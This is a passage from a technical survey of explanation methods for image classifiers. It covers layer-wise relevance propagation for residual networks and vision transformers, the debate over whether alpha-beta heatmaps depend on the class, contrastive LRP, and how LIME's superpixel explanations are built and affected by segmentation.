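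They tested it with ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They measured the class probability as pixels were added in order of relevance, and again as pixels were removed in that order. The score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. Splitting relevance by absolute size scored 0.545, and splitting it equally scored 0.517. Sending all relevance through the block, except where the skip connection itself has weights, scored 0.510. Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces coarse heatmaps from a late layer, scored 0.371, and an older implementation of LRP scored only 0.011.

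Most of the lead over Grad-CAM comes from a step outside LRP. Otsuki and colleagues round the finished heatmap to eight levels, which raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510 in their comparison. Rounding only creates ties between pixels, so it cannot reveal which ones matter. The score probably rises because tied pixels are added and removed in larger groups, and tests of this kind are sensitive to how scattered the altered pixels are. The splitting method changes the score by only about 0.03.

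Nyiri and Gibaru instead normalise the relevance from each route before adding the two together at this junction, because they found that artefacts appear in the heatmap when the magnitudes differ.

### Transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a vector. In its attention layers, every patch receives a weighted average of vectors called values, which are computed from all patches. The weights come from applying a softmax to products of two other sets of vectors, queries and keys, so they change with the image. The mean and variance in layer normalisation also change, because the network recomputes them for each input, unlike those in batch normalisation. Neither operation is a fixed weighted sum, so the usual LRP rules do not apply directly.

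One solution treats the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants and passes relevance only through the values. As *Playing the Network Backward* explains, several methods do this, while AttnLRP also follows the softmax and the product of queries and keys. For an operation with output $f_j$ and inputs $x_i$, Achtibat and colleagues use

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x)},$$

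and assign the remainder to a bias. In a linear layer this is simply LRP-0, which in practice needs a stabilising constant. For a softmax with outputs $s_i$, taking the actual input as the reference point gives

$$R_i = x_i \Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big),$$

where $R_i^{\text{out}}$ is the relevance of output $i$. An input gains relevance through its own output and loses some because it takes weight from the others.

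The alpha-beta rule is poorly suited to transformers because its derivation needs non-negative inputs, whereas layer normalisation centres its outputs around zero and makes many of them negative. The definition of alpha1-beta0 also becomes ambiguous, because a negative activation times a negative weight is a positive contribution, which the formula from Bach and colleagues counts and the version with $w^+$ leaves out. Recent applications tend to use the epsilon rule instead. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) combines the AttnLRP rules with epsilon for a model that reads both images and text. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) applies epsilon, with a constant of 0.25, to the linear and convolutional layers of a weather model built on a Swin transformer. It passes relevance through layer normalisation unchanged and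 splits it equally at skip connections. For ordinary vision transformers, the main alternative is the gamma rule, as in the ViT-B/16 test described in the previous section.

Products also break conservation. For $f = ab$, the formula above assigns the full relevance to both $a$ and $b$, so the total doubles. Halving both shares restores conservation, but the result depends on how the factors are grouped. If a network computes $(ab)c$, $c$ receives half of the relevance and $a$ a quarter. If it computes $a(bc)$, these shares are reversed, although the output is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* criticizes AttnLRP for this violation of implementation invariance. It also found that skipping the softmax and propagating relevance only through the values agreed better with the effect of removing inputs.

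Relevance can also go missing in vision transformers, many of which add a vector for each patch's location to the vector for its content. If the location vector contributes 1 and the content vector contributes 3 to a sum with a relevance of 4, LRP-0 assigns 1 to the location. No pixel receives that share, so the heatmap adds up to less than the score even when every layer conserves relevance. One could add the missing share to the patch at that location, but the heatmap would then mix what the patch shows with where it is.

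Applying LRP to new architectures also requires a good deal of programming. The Swin transformer, for example, shifts its grid of patches between layers, and the backward pass has to undo each shift exactly or the heatmap no longer lines up with the image. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which aims to work on any model by following the graph of operations that the software has recorded. When a rule needs an activation that is unavailable, the algorithm issues a "promise" and fills it in once it reaches a point from which it can recompute the value. At skip connections, one branch may need a value that can only arrive through the other, while the other needs relevance from the first. The algorithm then sends the promises ahead of the relevance until it finds the missing value. This automates the order of the calculation, but each operation still needs a propagation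 rule.

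## Why the heatmaps trace contours, and whether they depend on the class

Heatmaps made with the alpha-beta rule often look like line drawings of the photograph. The formula has no term for edges, so the outlines must come from the network's layers. A heatmap could trace outlines and still depend on the class if different classes brought out different lines. Critics of LRP argue that under alpha1-beta0 the lines differ little between classes.

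### From contrast detectors to outlines

Many detectors in the first convolutional layers of an image network respond to local differences in brightness or colour. A simple one has a weight of −1 for one pixel and 1 for its right-hand neighbour. Given a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, it outputs 0, 0, 4, 0, 0. The detector is inactive over the flat parts, and an inactive neuron receives no relevance, so all the relevance that reaches this row passes through the one position at the edge.

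The rule for the first layer then determines how the line looks. If the active position has a relevance of 4, the two pixels beside the edge receive:

| First-layer rule | Dark pixel (1) | Bright pixel (5) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 5 |
| alpha1-beta0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bounded-input, range 0 to 5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Flat | 2 | 2 |

Alpha1-beta0 produces a line one pixel wide on the bright side, while the bounded-input and flat rules produce a softer line across both pixels. Real detectors have larger windows, and the flat rule spreads relevance over the whole window, so the line becomes thicker still. Max pooling with winner-take-all thins the line. If neighbouring positions respond with 3 and 4, the position with 4 receives all the relevance.

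This arithmetic follows from the rules, but only experiments can show how much of a real heatmap it explains. Binder and colleagues propagated the sum of the activations at layer 12 of VGG-16 back to the pixels, without choosing a class. On three photographs, uniform surfaces such as a lake and grass already had less relevance than their surroundings. In the supplement to their paper, Binder, Weber and colleagues also report that at least 30% of the activations are zero in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, so a large part of those layers cannot receive relevance.

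The role of max pooling is less certain. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found sharper heatmaps for VGG-16 than for GoogLeNet. They attribute the difference to GoogLeNet's few average-pooling layers, since VGG-16 uses only max pooling. But the two networks differ in many other ways. AlexNet also uses max pooling, yet its heatmaps were blurry, which they attribute to its limited capacity. Changing only the pooling layers in one network would be a better test.

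The heatmaps often trace outlines, but not always. A detector whose weights do not cancel can respond to a plain patch of colour, and Bach and colleagues report that some of their heatmaps marked large areas of one colour.

### The lamp in front of the wallpaper

Bach and colleagues' heatmaps did not mark every strong edge in the picture, as they would have if relevance depended only on early contrast detectors. The researchers tested this on three photographs, two of table lamps and one of a rooster. One lamp stood in front of boldly patterned wallpaper full of strong edges, but the lamp received high relevance and the wallpaper very little. The artificial edges at the border, where the researchers had padded the photograph to make it square, also received very little. In another example, an espresso cup had high relevance along its rim and handle, but the edges of the grey sweets beside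 it had little.

The layers above the edge detectors must therefore determine which edges receive relevance. A detector at the edge of the wallpaper is active, but it receives little relevance if the neurons it feeds are inactive or have little relevance.

The lamp example rules out a plain edge detector, at least for these few images. It does not show that the selection depends on the class, because the published heatmaps explain each photograph only for the class of its main object. The network's middle layers may respond weakly to wallpaper whatever the class. In that case, a heatmap for "rooster" computed on the lamp photograph would also mark the lamp. Testing for class dependence requires comparing heatmaps of the same photograph for two classes.

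### The same photograph, explained for several classes

Gu and colleagues did this with AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using the bounded-input rule in the first layer and alpha1-beta0 above it, as deep Taylor decomposition recommends. For each photograph, they made one heatmap for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four heatmaps were almost identical. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmaps highlighted both animals, regardless of which one they were meant to explain.

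They attribute this to information that every backward pass shares, namely which ReLU neurons are active and which neuron had the largest value in each max-pooling block. This information does not depend on the class, so relevance can reach only the same pixels for every class. But LRP-0 depends on the same information, and its values can change greatly with the class. Sixt and colleagues reject the explanation and look instead at the signs of the numbers that the backward pass multiplies.

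Adding a second class to the small network from the earlier sections shows the difference. The first class has the score $2h_1 - h_2$ and the second has the score $-h_1 + 2h_2$. Both scores equal 2 at the input $(1, 2, 1)$. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity of the two heatmaps, which is 1 if they differ only in scale, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

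| Rule | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (3, 2, −3) | (−3, 2, 3) | −0.64 |
| alpha2-beta1 | (4.67, 2.67, −5.33) | (−5.33, 2.67, 4.67) | −0.74 |
| alpha1-beta0 | (0.67, 1.33, 0) | (0, 1.33, 0.67) | 0.80 |

Under alpha1-beta0, the first class sends all its relevance to $h_1$ and the second sends all of it to $h_2$, so the two relevance vectors have a similarity of 0 in the hidden layer. One layer down, the similarity rises to 0.80 because both hidden neurons pass most of their relevance to $x_2$.

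### Why more layers make the heatmaps more alike

If $v$ is the relevance at the top and $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are the layers' matrices of fractions from the pixels upward, with one column for each upper neuron, then the heatmap is

$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v.$$

Under alpha1-beta0 no entry is negative, and without biases each column sums to 1. Each layer therefore replaces a neuron's relevance with a weighted average of columns, and averaging brings different starting points closer together. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the matrix

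$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and another with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Gap in first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
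| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 |

Each layer shrinks the gap to 30% of its previous size. In the random walk described earlier, this means the walker's position after enough steps no longer depends on where the walk began.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version for a sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit. If no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are at right angles, the product of the matrices approaches a rank-one matrix $c\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix can only produce vectors inside that cone, so the cone narrows toward a single direction with each layer.

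Once the product has rank one, the heatmap is

$$R = c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c.$$

The class affects only $v$, and $v$ now affects only the number $\gamma^\top v$. So every class has the same picture $c$, multiplied by a different number. If relevance is conserved, that number is the class score. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes this difference, except that a negative score reverses the colours.

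The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many layers, and how close a real, finite network comes to it depends on how much its neurons' inputs overlap. In a fully connected layer, every neuron uses all the inputs, so the columns mix quickly. In a convolutional layer, distant positions share no inputs, so they mix more slowly. With 1 by 1 windows, positions don't mix at all, and each converges separately.

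The proof does not cover settings with $\beta$ above zero, because their matrices contain negative entries. In the small network, alpha2-beta1 separated the two classes more than LRP-0 did. Whether it also does so in a large network would have to be tested.

### Measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They computed all results on 200 validation images.

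One experiment used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for alpha1-beta0 and similar methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for methods without the convergence problem. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the alpha1-beta0 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" looked the same. After the researchers rescaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371.

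Another experiment did not involve classes. The researchers put two sets of random relevance values into a high layer, propagated each set down, and measured the cosine similarity of the two results at every layer. They used five random vectors per image, for 1,000 paths in total. Every backward method they tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

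Alpha2-beta1 converged too, so its negative messages do not prevent convergence in networks of this size. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Still larger values avoided it, but the heatmaps then had the kind of noise that the alpha-beta rule was supposed to remove. This fits the earlier finding that a high $\beta$ makes heatmaps less faithful.

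Depth is not the only cause, since the median similarity under alpha1-beta0 exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. Two unit vectors with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by a vector of length 0.14, while at 0.999999 that length is only 0.0014.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why so few people had noticed the problem. Nobody has a correct heatmap to compare with, so it is easy to blame the network for an odd one. Most pictures in the standard image collections have only one labelled object, so a heatmap that marks every object looks right. The problem may also do little harm in some applications, such as the Alzheimer's study by Böhle and colleagues, where local signs of damage are enough to predict the disease and a scan contains no second object to confuse with the first.

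### What composites change

Composites help make heatmaps more class-specific by using LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers at the top, where the mixing is fastest. In an example from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the VGG-16 composites mark the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "Bernese mountain dog". With alpha1-beta0 throughout, both heatmaps mark the same areas. Their Pascal VOC comparison also measured the share of positive relevance inside an object's bounding box. For objects whose boxes covered at most a quarter of the image, this share was 16% with alpha1-beta0 throughout and 31% with the composite, compared with 10% if relevance were spread evenly.

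Sixt and colleagues found a limit to this improvement. In VGG-16, two random relevance vectors remained different through the fully connected layers but began to converge at the first layer that used the alpha-beta rule. When they changed the weights at the top of the network, parts of the heatmap became stronger or weaker, but the lines within each part seemed to stay the same. The choice of class can therefore make the cat brighter than the dog, but it has little influence on which details of the cat stand out.

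The results for VGG-16 do not carry over to ResNet-50, where composites did not solve even the coarse problem. ResNet-50 has a single fully connected layer, and below it a layer that averages over all positions. In the backward pass, the averaging layer gives every position the same gradient. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 windows are enough to connect all of it.

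If the class hardly affects the fine lines, a heatmap that outlines an animal is weak evidence that the network recognised the animal by its outline. Sixt and colleagues point to a 2019 experiment in which networks trained on ImageNet classified a cat's shape filled with elephant skin as an elephant. The networks relied more on texture than on shape, yet the heatmaps emphasised contours. The contrast is not absolute, because texture also consists of small edges and some LRP heatmaps mark fur. Still, it is a reason for caution about concluding, as in the horse comparison, that a network based its decision on the contour. Altering shape and texture separately would test that directly.

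### Randomising the network from the top

Much of the dispute concerns a different test, which *Sanity checks for saliency maps* introduced in 2018. The tester replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the first, and computes a new heatmap after each step. The class scores soon become meaningless. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on the weights that changed.

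Sixt and colleagues ran this test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the converging methods, the heatmaps stayed close to the originals even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes only reversed the colours, as the rank-one formula predicts. The weight-independent bounds on the alpha-beta rule offer another partial explanation, since rescaling a layer's weights leaves its fractions unchanged.

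Binder and colleagues, who include several developers of LRP, replied in 2023. They accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations, but they object to ranking methods by the size of the change. They start from two tests on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 that gave conflicting results. Gradient methods did best in the randomisation test. But in the patch-blurring test, on 1,000 ImageNet images, several LRP variants lowered the class probability much more than the gradient methods did. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, also lowered it much more than the other gradient methods. The supplement repeats the blurring test on 4,000 more ImageNet images and on 5,000 each from Pascal VOC and MSCOCO, a collection of scenes with several objects. The gap between LRP and the gradient methods was still visible on MSCOCO.

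Binder and colleagues explain part of the conflict by noise. SSIM compares two heatmaps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch. It multiplies a factor for the patches' means, which is never larger than 1, by a factor for their variation,

$$\frac{C + 2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{C + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)},$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If both heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.04 and $C = 0.0009$, this factor is then only 0.011. A method that drew random pictures would score almost perfectly on the test, though it explains nothing. Rank correlation and squared error have the same weakness. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their success may have nothing to do with the weights.

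Another part of the argument is that randomising the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, whatever its weights. Such a pixel should have no relevance either before or after. Among the pixels that do matter, those that cause strong activations tend to keep their influence. Consider a neuron with random weights and two groups of inputs, $L$ and $S$, where every activation in $L$ is at least $K$ times as large as any in $S$. If the total contribution of $L$ is positive, the probability that $S$ contributes at least as much is at most

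$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right).$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this is about 6%. If $S$ has nine times as many inputs, it is about 17%. The result covers one neuron, and Binder and colleagues use examples to support extending it to whole networks. They randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 with five different seeds and computed heatmaps using a composite with the gamma rule. A fish's outline, a hat and a golf ball remained visible in the heatmaps, while the lake and the grass remained faint.

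Skip connections preserve even more. Randomising one layer in the last block of ResNet-34 left the 1,000 class scores clearly correlated with their old values, because most of the signal went around that layer. The part of the heatmap that came through the skip connection also hardly changed. Since the network still gave similar outputs, a faithful heatmap had to stay similar too.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can only show whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation. They suggest randomising from the bottom up as a possible alternative, because it removes the strong activations that otherwise persist.

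### What survives of the criticism and the reply

The reply succeeds against rankings based on parameter randomisation, and it also weakens one reading of the numbers from Sixt and colleagues. An SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8 for two classes does not prove that a method responds usefully to the class, because noise can also lower the similarity. Kohlbrenner and colleagues judged by eye that LRP-0 heatmaps of VGG-16 marked the same areas for the cat and the dog, even though LRP-0 does not converge.

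But the main criticism does not depend on randomised weights, because the comparison of two classes and the propagation of two random relevance vectors both use the trained network unchanged. Noise cannot explain an SSIM close to 1. The argument about unresponsive pixels explains why grass stays dark for every class, but the lower layers respond to both animals, so it does not explain why a dog should be as relevant to "cat" as the cat is.

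The blurring tests also do not show whether the heatmaps depend on the class. Guided backpropagation did well in them, even though its heatmaps did not change when the last layer was altered in the randomisation test. In a photograph with one main object, a method can do well by marking whatever the network responds to most strongly. MSCOCO has several objects per picture, but the researchers explained only the highest-scoring label. A heatmap can therefore reliably find the pixels that the network uses without clearly showing which class they support.

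The criticism is strongest when alpha1-beta0 is applied in every layer. The resulting heatmap should not be used to explain why the network chose one class over another. For VGG-16 with a composite, the evidence supports a narrower criticism, because the coarse distribution of relevance depends on the class but the fine contours mostly do not. Similar heatmaps for different classes can also be correct. For example, the scores for two breeds of cat may depend on nearly the same pixels.

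### Subtracting what the classes share

Gu and colleagues proposed a remedy called contrastive LRP. It computes one heatmap for the chosen class and another for its opposite, then keeps only the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{opposite}}).$$

The opposite of the chosen class can be constructed in two ways. The first takes the chosen class's score, divides it equally among all the other classes and propagates it from there. The second reverses the signs of the weights that lead to the chosen class. Because relevance is conserved, the heatmaps for the class and its opposite have the same total, so one can be subtracted from the other without rescaling.

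In the small network with two classes, the alpha1-beta0 heatmaps were (0.67, 1.33, 0) and (0, 1.33, 0.67). The first version of contrastive LRP gives (0.67, 0, 0) for the first class. This singles out $x_1$, and setting $x_1$ to zero does change the scores from 2 and 2 to −1 and 5. But $x_2$ gets no relevance, although setting it to zero would lower the score of the first class from 2 to 0. The contrastive heatmap shows what favours one class over the others and leaves out evidence they share. Its values also no longer add up to the score.

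On photographs of zebras and elephants, both versions marked only the animals of the class being explained, even where two herds mixed. Gu and colleagues then took 50,000 ImageNet images, replaced the 9 by 9 pixels around the highest point of each heatmap with average values, and recorded how much the output for the correct class dropped.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
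| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, first version | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, second version | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Contrastive LRP's gain over ordinary LRP is up to 29% on AlexNet but only 3% to 5% on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, so this test does little to measure how well a method tells objects apart. In a second test, Gu and colleagues kept the strongest part of each heatmap and checked whether it lay inside the box around the object. Contrastive LRP consistently beat ordinary LRP on this second test.

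The method also works for neurons inside the network. For a picture of a toyshop, ordinary LRP gave almost the same heatmap for eight neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The contrastive heatmaps pointed to different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Covering the spot a heatmap marked usually lowered the matching neuron's activation the most. The small differences between LRP heatmaps therefore contain real information, which the shared part hides.

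Subtracting one heatmap from the other can recover only the differences that remain after the backward pass. If the product of matrices had exactly rank one, the two heatmaps would be identical and the result would be zero everywhere. Sixt and colleagues therefore say that contrastive LRP does not solve the convergence problem. Gu and colleagues report that the heatmaps do not always make sense for every class, and that those for similar classes still look alike.

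## How LIME builds a superpixel explanation

LIME's explanations depend on how to divide the image into superpixels, what to put in place of a hidden superpixel, which altered copies of the image to test, and how to fit a simple model to the classifier's outputs. LIME has no backward pass, so it needs no propagation rule, and relevance cannot mix as it is passed back through the network.

### The algorithm of 2016

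A segmentation algorithm first divides the image into $d$ superpixels. A list $z'$ of $d$ ones and zeros then describes each altered copy. A patch marked 1 keeps its pixels, and filler replaces a patch marked 0. LIME draws many lists at random, builds the corresponding images $z$ and records the classifier's probability $f(z)$ for the chosen class. It then fits a linear model to these results:

$$g(z') = w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k z'_k.$$

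The weight $w_k$ estimates how much the probability rises when patch $k$ is visible.

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the model that minimises

$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The kernel $\pi_x$ makes copies close to the original image $x$ count more in the fit. $D$ is a distance, and a small width $\sigma$ restricts the fit to close copies. The term $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short. It is zero if at most $K$ patches have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of $K$ patches would take too long, so LIME first selects $K$ patches with Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, then refits their weights by least squares.

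With $K = 10$, Ribeiro and colleagues displayed the patches with positive weights to explain why Inception called an acoustic guitar an electric one, and these patches highlighted the fretboard. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students judged the same pictures twice, so the second look may explain some of the change, but probably not all of it.

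### The usual settings

The published software differs from the paper in several ways, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe:

| | Paper | Python package, default |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden patches per copy | draws the number uniformly | hides each patch with probability 1/2 |
| Filler | grey | the patch's own mean colour |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine, between lists of ones and zeros |
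| Regression | Lasso, then least squares | ridge |

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks them without making them zero. By default, the LIME package segments the image with quickshift, an algorithm that links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser region of colour and position, and then draws 1,000 copies. Garreau and Mardaoui counted an average of about 60 patches per photograph. Each patch has a 50% chance of being hidden, so almost all copies of such a photograph have between 20 and 40 hidden patches, and the classifier hardly ever receives a nearly intact image.

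The lime package's documentation lists several ways to select patches. The automatic setting adds patches one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise keeps those with the largest weights. The R version has its own defaults of 50 superpixels, 1,000 copies and grey filler, according to R-universe's *Package 'lime'*. Readers therefore can't tell which procedure produced a LIME explanation unless the settings are reported.

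### All eight patterns of the small network

The calculation below applies a simplified version of LIME to the three-input network from the earlier sections. It treats each input as a patch and sets hidden inputs to zero. There are only eight on/off patterns, so the calculation uses each one once instead of sampling at random. It gives all patterns equal weight, explains the score instead of a probability, and leaves out the ridge penalty and the limit $K$.

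| Pattern ($x_1 x_2 x_3$) | Network's output | Linear model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 110 | 5 | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 011 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When every pattern appears once, the least-squares weight of an input is the average output when that input is visible minus the average when it is hidden. For $x_1$ these averages are $(2+5+0+2)/4 = 2.25$ and $(0+2-1-1)/4 = 0$, so its weight is 2.25. The other two weights are 1.75 and −2.25, and the intercept is 0.25. LRP-0 gave the same signs, with scores of 3, 2 and −3.

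The three weights add up to 1.75, while the score is 2. Adding the intercept gives exactly 2 here only because the error for the pattern 111 is zero. LIME does not enforce conservation. The linear model accounts for 91% of the variation in the eight outputs ($R^2$), and the package returns this figure with every explanation.

### What a linear model leaves out

The remaining 9% comes from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on whether another is visible. With $z_k$ equal to 1 if input $k$ is visible and 0 otherwise, this formula reproduces all eight outputs exactly:

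$$f = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - z_3 + z_1 z_2 - z_1 z_3 - 2 z_2 z_3 + z_1 z_2 z_3.$$

A linear model has no place for the products, so it has to divide them among the single inputs. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out how. They prove that as the number of copies grows, the weights settle on fixed values, and that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. If the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, the limit for patch $j$ is

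$$w_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big),$$

which is the difference of averages used above. For a detector that fires only if $p$ patches are all visible, each of them receives $1/2^{p-1}$. Half of every two-way product and a quarter of the three-way product therefore go to each input involved. For $x_1$ this gives $2 + 1/2 - 1/2 + 1/4 = 2.25$, as before.

A user cannot tell from LIME's weights how patches combine to produce the output. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 only if two patches are both visible, and another outputs 1 if either is visible. In both cases, each patch gets a weight of 0.5 and $R^2$ is 2/3. Only the intercept differs, and the usual display leaves it out. If a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of the two patches is visible, both weights are zero.

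The detector's weights also shrink as the image is cut into smaller patches. Garreau and Mardaoui note that if even a very small part of a shape falls in a second patch, the weight of the first is halved. With two patches, the weights still add up to 1. If the shape crosses five patches, each gets a weight of 1/16 and the total is only 0.31, although the detector depends on the shape just as much.

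For a linear classifier with pixel weights $\lambda_u$, pixel values $\xi_u$ and filler values $\bar\xi_u$, the limit is simpler and does not depend on the kernel:

$$w_j = \sum_{u \in \text{patch } j} \lambda_u (\xi_u - \bar\xi_u).$$

Each patch then gets the sum of its pixels' contributions, measured from the filler. For curved functions, Garreau and Mardaoui replaced $\lambda_u$ with the gradient averaged along the straight line from the filler image to the original. On 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images, they compared the top five patches under this approximation with LIME's top five, using the Jaccard index (the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either). The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for the deepest network they trained, which had 12 layers. On ImageNet photographs, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 for three standard networks, compared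 with 0.05 for patches chosen at random. LIME's weights for large networks are therefore somewhat related to summed gradients, but the simple formula no longer predicts them.

These results are reassuring mainly for simple models. The proof that the weights settle requires a number of copies that grows with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of patches and $\nu$ is the kernel width in the package. At 60 patches and the default width of 0.25, this factor is about $10^{40}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a run with 1,000 copies. Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments on handwritten digits closely matched the predicted limits with 1,000 copies, so the bound is very pessimistic for simple detectors.

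### Segmentation decides what the explanation can contain

LIME gives each patch a single weight. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the small network form one patch, that patch gets a weight of −0.5 and $x_1$ gets 2.5. The opposition from $x_3$ outweighs the support from $x_2$, so a display of positive patches would show only $x_1$. The same can happen in a photograph, where one superpixel may contain parts of different objects, as *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out. Some evidence does not belong to any patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro, a label that no set of visible and hidden patches can explain.

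Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, measured how much the segmentation algorithm affects LIME's explanations. They trained a ResNet-50 that detected malaria in images of blood cells with 96% accuracy. They then compared LIME's top patch with the area people had marked in 85 correctly recognised infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite. The table gives the average Jaccard index.

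| Segmentation | Overlap with marked area | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

SLIC clusters pixels by colour and position, Felzenszwalb's algorithm merges regions along weak edges, and watershed floods the image from chosen starting points as if brightness changes were hills. In the comparison by Schallner and colleagues, the settings mattered more than the algorithm, since tuning quickshift raised the overlap by 0.37 and switching from tuned quickshift to the best algorithm added only 0.09. The comparison seems to favour compact watershed, but they tuned the methods to maximise the same overlap they report, and they used images with one small target, which suits small, even patches. They expect compact watershed to do worse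 on large, irregular features. The overlap measures agreement with people, who may look for something other than what the network uses.

Scanned documents are a harder case, because their meaning lies in text blocks and layout. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a ResNet-50 that sorts documents into 16 types. They used invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confuses. They compared quickshift and SLIC with a plain grid and with boxes around text found by character recognition. Consistency is the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same image. Insertion is the area under the class-probability curve as the top regions are restored one at a time, and deletion is the same area as they are removed.

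| Regions | Consistency | $R^2$ | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and 4 by 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

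The text boxes did best on insertion and deletion, and their $R^2$ was close to the highest in the study. They also revealed that the network relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw of this collection that superpixels often obscured. A 16-cell grid that ignored the page layout was the most consistent, and consistency fell steadily as Telnoff and colleagues laid finer grids around the text boxes. A regression with fewer unknowns gives more stable results from the same number of copies, so much of the text boxes' gain in consistency may come from having fewer regions rather than from following the layout.

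### What replaces a hidden patch

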